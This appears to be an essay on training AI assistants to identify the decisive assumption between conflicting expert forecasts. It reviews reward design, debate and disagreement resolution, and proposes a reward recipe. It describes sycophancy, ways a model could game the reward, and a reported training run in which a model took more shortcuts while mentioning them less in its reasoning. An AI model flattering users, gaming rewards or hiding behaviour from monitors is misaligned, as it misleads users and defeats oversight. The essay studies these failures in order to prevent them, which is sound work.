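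Raters also like replies that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research on this, including an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win. It also cites a 2025 study in which models backed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they had read. An assistant that does this could endorse Expert B's forecast to an official who hopes to avoid paying for a ward, and Expert A's to a colleague who wants the ward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

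*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because a choice between two replies can't show whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable. That seems too strong. A developer could show raters the result of a swap test beside each reply, which would give them a reason to mark down a confident verdict. Corrections to the training itself also look promising. The method in *One Bias After Another* reduced the bias against uncertainty in every reward model tested, and models that had ranked the plain answers correctly still preferred the direct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a limit that stops training from making a model agree with users more than it did before, while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training. A similar limit on verdicts would preserve any habit the assistant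 already had of giving conditional answers, but it wouldn't teach the assistant to find the right condition.

### Rubrics and written principles

Reinforcement learning against a rubric, such as the four-point one for the bed forecasts, can reward a conditional answer even if most raters would have chosen the verdict. But a developer who needs thousands of rubrics will have a language model write them, and if that model's rubric wrongly says the dispute depends on the hospitalisation rate, training will teach the assistant the same mistake.

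A general rubric avoids that problem but leaves more to the judging model, whose preferences can differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models with people's on 100 questions. The mismatch was over 50% for vague replies and for replies full of jargon, both of which the reward models favoured more than people did, but only about 15% for neatly structured replies. Language models acting as judges also diverged from people, most of all over long and vague replies. A rubric line such as "identifies the key uncertainties" would probably reward a reply like the ten caveats.

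Developers also train on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using a list of principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then judges which of two new replies fits the principles better, and its choices replace some human ratings. One principle could be "When forecasts conflict, name the assumption that would change the conclusion." This seems well suited to teaching an assistant when to give a conditional answer. It does much less to teach it how to find the assumption, because a model that has overlooked immunity can apply the principle and write about the hospitalisation rate instead.

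### Training on later outcomes

Forecasting questions eventually get answers, and a developer can use those as the reward. The Brier score suits this because it favours honesty. If the real chance of an event is q and the assistant says p, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the assistant's answer, so the best answer is q. If the true chance of a shortage is 64%, answering 64% gives an average penalty of 0.23, while answering 100% gives 0.36.

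Turtel and colleagues have published several papers on training of this kind since 2025. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions in bulk from daily news. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also train a model to search for evidence. Their fairly small open-weight model answered more than 2,100 Polymarket questions, using only web pages and financial data from before each question's cut-off date. It made several attempts at each question, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. After training, its probabilities were 30–40% better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the events happened.

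The trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score across 265 further questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is too small to tell which model forecasts better, but the trained model cost about 5% as much to run.

Training also reduced the model's searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, although the reward depended only on the final probability. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as growing discipline. It might be a drawback for the user with two bed forecasts, because an assistant that stops searching once it has a reasonable number may never find that half the city was ill last winter.

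An outcome reward gives the same score to a 64% forecast whether the model considered immunity or averaged whatever figures appeared in news reports. As Dai and colleagues point out, research on training forecasters mostly measures accuracy, not whether a model picks out the informative signals.

Dai and colleagues' own score, which measures how far a prediction market moves when a crux is resolved, could be used to reward a model directly for its choice of crux. But a single question's score depends heavily on which answer comes up. By Expert A's figures, a developer would need about 175 questions like the mid-season survey to reduce the typical error in the average score to a tenth of that average. The score gives no credit for questions that can't be resolved, which discourages vagueness. A model trained on it could still learn to ask about whichever announcement is due next, because any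 large price movement counts.

### Debate and Disagreement Resolution

Other methods have two models work on the same question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In debate, each model defends one answer and the judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed this in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Some later studies trained models to win debates and found that judges became more accurate, but the models may learn to be persuasive rather than truthful. A model that has to defend Expert B's forecast gains nothing by pointing out that the forecast depends on unproven immunity.

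*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative based on double crux, in which two models work together to find the right answer. In each round, each model reads the other's argument, states the crux of their disagreement, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

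The researchers used 620 hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. They tried two pairs of models and two weak judges.

| Who answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| The better model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

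Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so the debates gave these judges no useful information about which model was right. Disagreement Resolution did better than debate, but worse than a judge who always copied the better model would have done. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than Disagreement Resolution.

The models agreed on an answer before the judge was involved in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted that answer at least 99.5% of the time. So most of the remaining errors are what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model that had been right switches to the other model's wrong answer. That happened on over a third of the questions.

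The models' stated confidence was little help in detecting these traps. Jiang and colleagues count high confidence as 75%, so a model that always reported high confidence would have an average squared error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6, one of the models, came close to this, with errors of about 0.07 and 0.54.

Agreement isn't the aim for the two bed forecasts, because if two copies of an assistant settle on 280 beds, the user loses the disagreement that made the question worth asking. Agreement is also weak evidence that the cruxes the models named were good ones, since the models in the study nearly always agreed. Jiang and colleagues used the method only on finished models and left training for later work. A developer who wants to train with it could give Expert A's model to one copy of the assistant and Expert B's to the other, and reward both only when they agree on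 a crux that passes the swap test. The copies would then get no reward for ending the dispute early.

Using human judges adds further problems. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that a model was right most of the time and had them answer difficult questions with its help. The 2026 conference version, *Confirmation Bias*, reports that the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, and people who had first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. Seeing both arguments helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, freelancers went online to research questions on law, surgery and an invented language, and became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

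These were short exercises, not full debates, so they don't show that debate fails. But they suggest that a rater who checks an assistant's claim that immunity is the crux will often end up more convinced of it, whether or not it is true. It is safer to have a program do the checking wherever possible.

### A proposed training recipe

The parts could fit together as follows. This is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

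1. Write pairs of forecast models as programs, with planted differences of which only one changes the conclusion.
2. Have different language models write the experts' reports, and vary how openly they state the decisive assumption.
3. Ask the assistant which expert is right, and collect several replies. Have another model match each assumption a reply calls important to a part of the program.
4. Run the swap test on those assumptions, and reward the ones that pass.
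5. Subtract something for each extra assumption the reply names.
6. Mix in pairs where one expert is simply wrong, and pairs with no single crux.
7. Test the trained assistant on real disputes that played no part in training.

A simple reward for the fourth and fifth steps is

reward = share of the minimal flipping sets that the reply names − c × number of other assumptions it names

Take the planted pair in which the first report forecasts 800 beds and the second forecasts 418. Only the attack rate changes the conclusion. Suppose c is 0.25 and the assistant gives four replies.

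| The reply names | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| The attack rate | 1 | +0.69 |
| All three disputed inputs | 0.5 | +0.19 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.31 |
| The hospitalisation rate | −0.25 | −0.56 |

If the developer trains as Afifi and colleagues did, replies that score above the group's average become more likely. The reply naming all three inputs is one of these, but only because two of the other replies are so poor. The assistant may therefore list every input for a while before it learns to choose among them.

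The size of the charge determines how sure the assistant has to be. Suppose it thinks an assumption has a chance p of being the crux. Naming it gains 1 with probability p and loses c otherwise, so naming it pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.25, naming an assumption improves the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being the crux. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 50%.

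The programs should also vary in how they combine their inputs. If every model only multiplied them, the assistant could find the crux without understanding the model, by picking the input with the largest ratio between the two experts' values. That method works for the attack rate, but it would fail for the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates on goods. The rates at which they discount future people's welfare differ by a factor of 15 and their elasticities by a factor of 2, yet the elasticity accounts for more of the gap. Some programs should therefore add their inputs, and others should include thresholds or feedback, such as people cutting their contacts as hospital wards fill up.

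Matching words to parts of a program can take little computing. Reber and colleagues used a small scoring model to compare cruxes, and estimated that it needed 86 times less computing than a language-model judge. But the model's accuracy is uncertain, and training would strain it in a way their study didn't, because a reply might earn credit for a phrase that the model happens to match with everything. People should check a sample of the matches throughout training.

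For the sixth step, suppose Expert A expects an attack rate of 2% and still reports 800 beds. But A's own figures multiply to 80 beds, so there will be no shortage, and the user has no assumption to investigate. The assistant should be rewarded for saying so. Training without such cases would teach it that every disagreement between experts has two reasonable sides.

The real disputes in the last step should be recent. A good test would use two runnable models published after the assistant's training data ends, so that the evaluator can swap assumptions between them and nobody has yet written down the answer. The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus would be a poor test, because language models are trained on years of commentary that identifies the discount rate as the main source of disagreement. Some disputes should be like the immigration study by Breznau's 73 teams, where the right reply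 is that no single choice explains the differences. Passing the test would not show whether the replies help people decide.

### How a model could game the reward

"It depends on how people behave" is true of almost any epidemic, and of most elections and housing markets. A matching program might still count it as covering the attack rate. To catch such generic cruxes, the developer can remove the names from the crux, show it to a judging model with five pairs of forecasts, and reward the assistant only if the judge picks the pair it came from. With a generic crux, the judge has about a one in five chance of picking correctly. However, the test can penalise broad cruxes that are correct, since whether people cut their contacts can decide how an epidemic goes. It also rewards detail, so the assistant may add details that neither report supports, such as an exact number of days that immunity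 lasts.

Long lists are easier to deal with because the penalty for each assumption already discourages them. However, a model can avoid some of the penalty by bundling assumptions under a broad phrase. "How the virus behaves" counts as one assumption but could cover all three inputs. The developer can prevent this by applying the penalty to every part of the program that a phrase covers. A larger penalty also discourages long lists, but users may not hear about a possible crux when the assistant is unsure. If the assistant gives immunity a 30% chance of being the crux, it will mention it when the penalty is 0.25 but not when the penalty is 1.

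A third trick is to invent the disagreement. The assistant could tell the user that Expert A assumes the hospital will cancel operations and Expert B assumes it won't, when neither has said so. Requiring a supporting passage from each report would prevent this, but it would also rule out immunity, which neither report mentions. So the developer should accept an unstated premise if the reply labels it as the assistant's own reading and the premise accounts for the gap in the numbers. Immunity accounts for the gap between 280 and 800 beds, while the invented dispute about operations explains none of it. This check is slower and costs more, because someone has to decide how to put each new premise into the program. Two premises may also explain a gap equally well.

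False symmetry is harder to see. The reward so far doesn't penalise an assistant for naming the right crux and then treating both answers as equally likely, which offends neither expert. In an invented city, the program can use a weighted draw to set whether last winter's virus protects people, and put evidence of matching strength into the documents. The developer can then grade the assistant's probability of protection with the Brier score, where lower is better. If the evidence supports only a 2% chance, an assistant that says 50% gets 0.25 every time, while one that says 2% averages 0.02. But invented evidence is tidier than real evidence, so an assistant that has learned to trust three invented antibody studies may trust three real ones too much.

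An assistant can score well in training while hedging on settled questions if those questions are rare. If one training pair in five contains a plain mistake, an assistant that never calls anyone wrong can still get up to 80% of the reward. The developer should report scores on those pairs separately, require a good score on them, and give full reward only if the reply opens by identifying the mistake. Too much pressure to find mistakes would make the assistant accuse competent experts of errors, which the developer can detect by counting how often it reports a mistake in pairs that contain none. Someone then has to decide how many false accusations to accept in order to avoid one missed mistake.

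### Penalising what a model writes

A penalty for each extra assumption applies to what the assistant writes, and such penalties can have side effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

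If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

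The same thing could happen with assumptions. If the penalty for extra assumptions also covered the assistant's working, the assistant might keep relying on the hospitalisation rate but stop writing it down, and a developer would lose the easiest way to detect that reliance. The penalty should therefore apply only to the final reply. Even then, the assistant could learn to leave out an assumption its own forecast depends on because it isn't sure the assumption would pass the swap test.

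To detect this, a developer can change the evidence and see whether the assistant's forecast moves. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a shortage at 64% and doesn't mention immunity. The developer adds three good studies showing that last winter's virus gives no protection, and asks again. If the figure rises to about 82%, the assistant was relying on immunity and should have told the user. The check needs at least one extra run for every assumption, and several if the assistant's answers vary, so it is practical only for a sample of replies.

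Repeating the check during training would show whether the assistant is leaving out more assumptions, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might be able to use it to tell whether the omissions come from the penalty for naming assumptions or from raters' preference for short, confident replies. If the penalty is the cause, lowering it would help, but the assistant would go back to naming more assumptions that don't matter.
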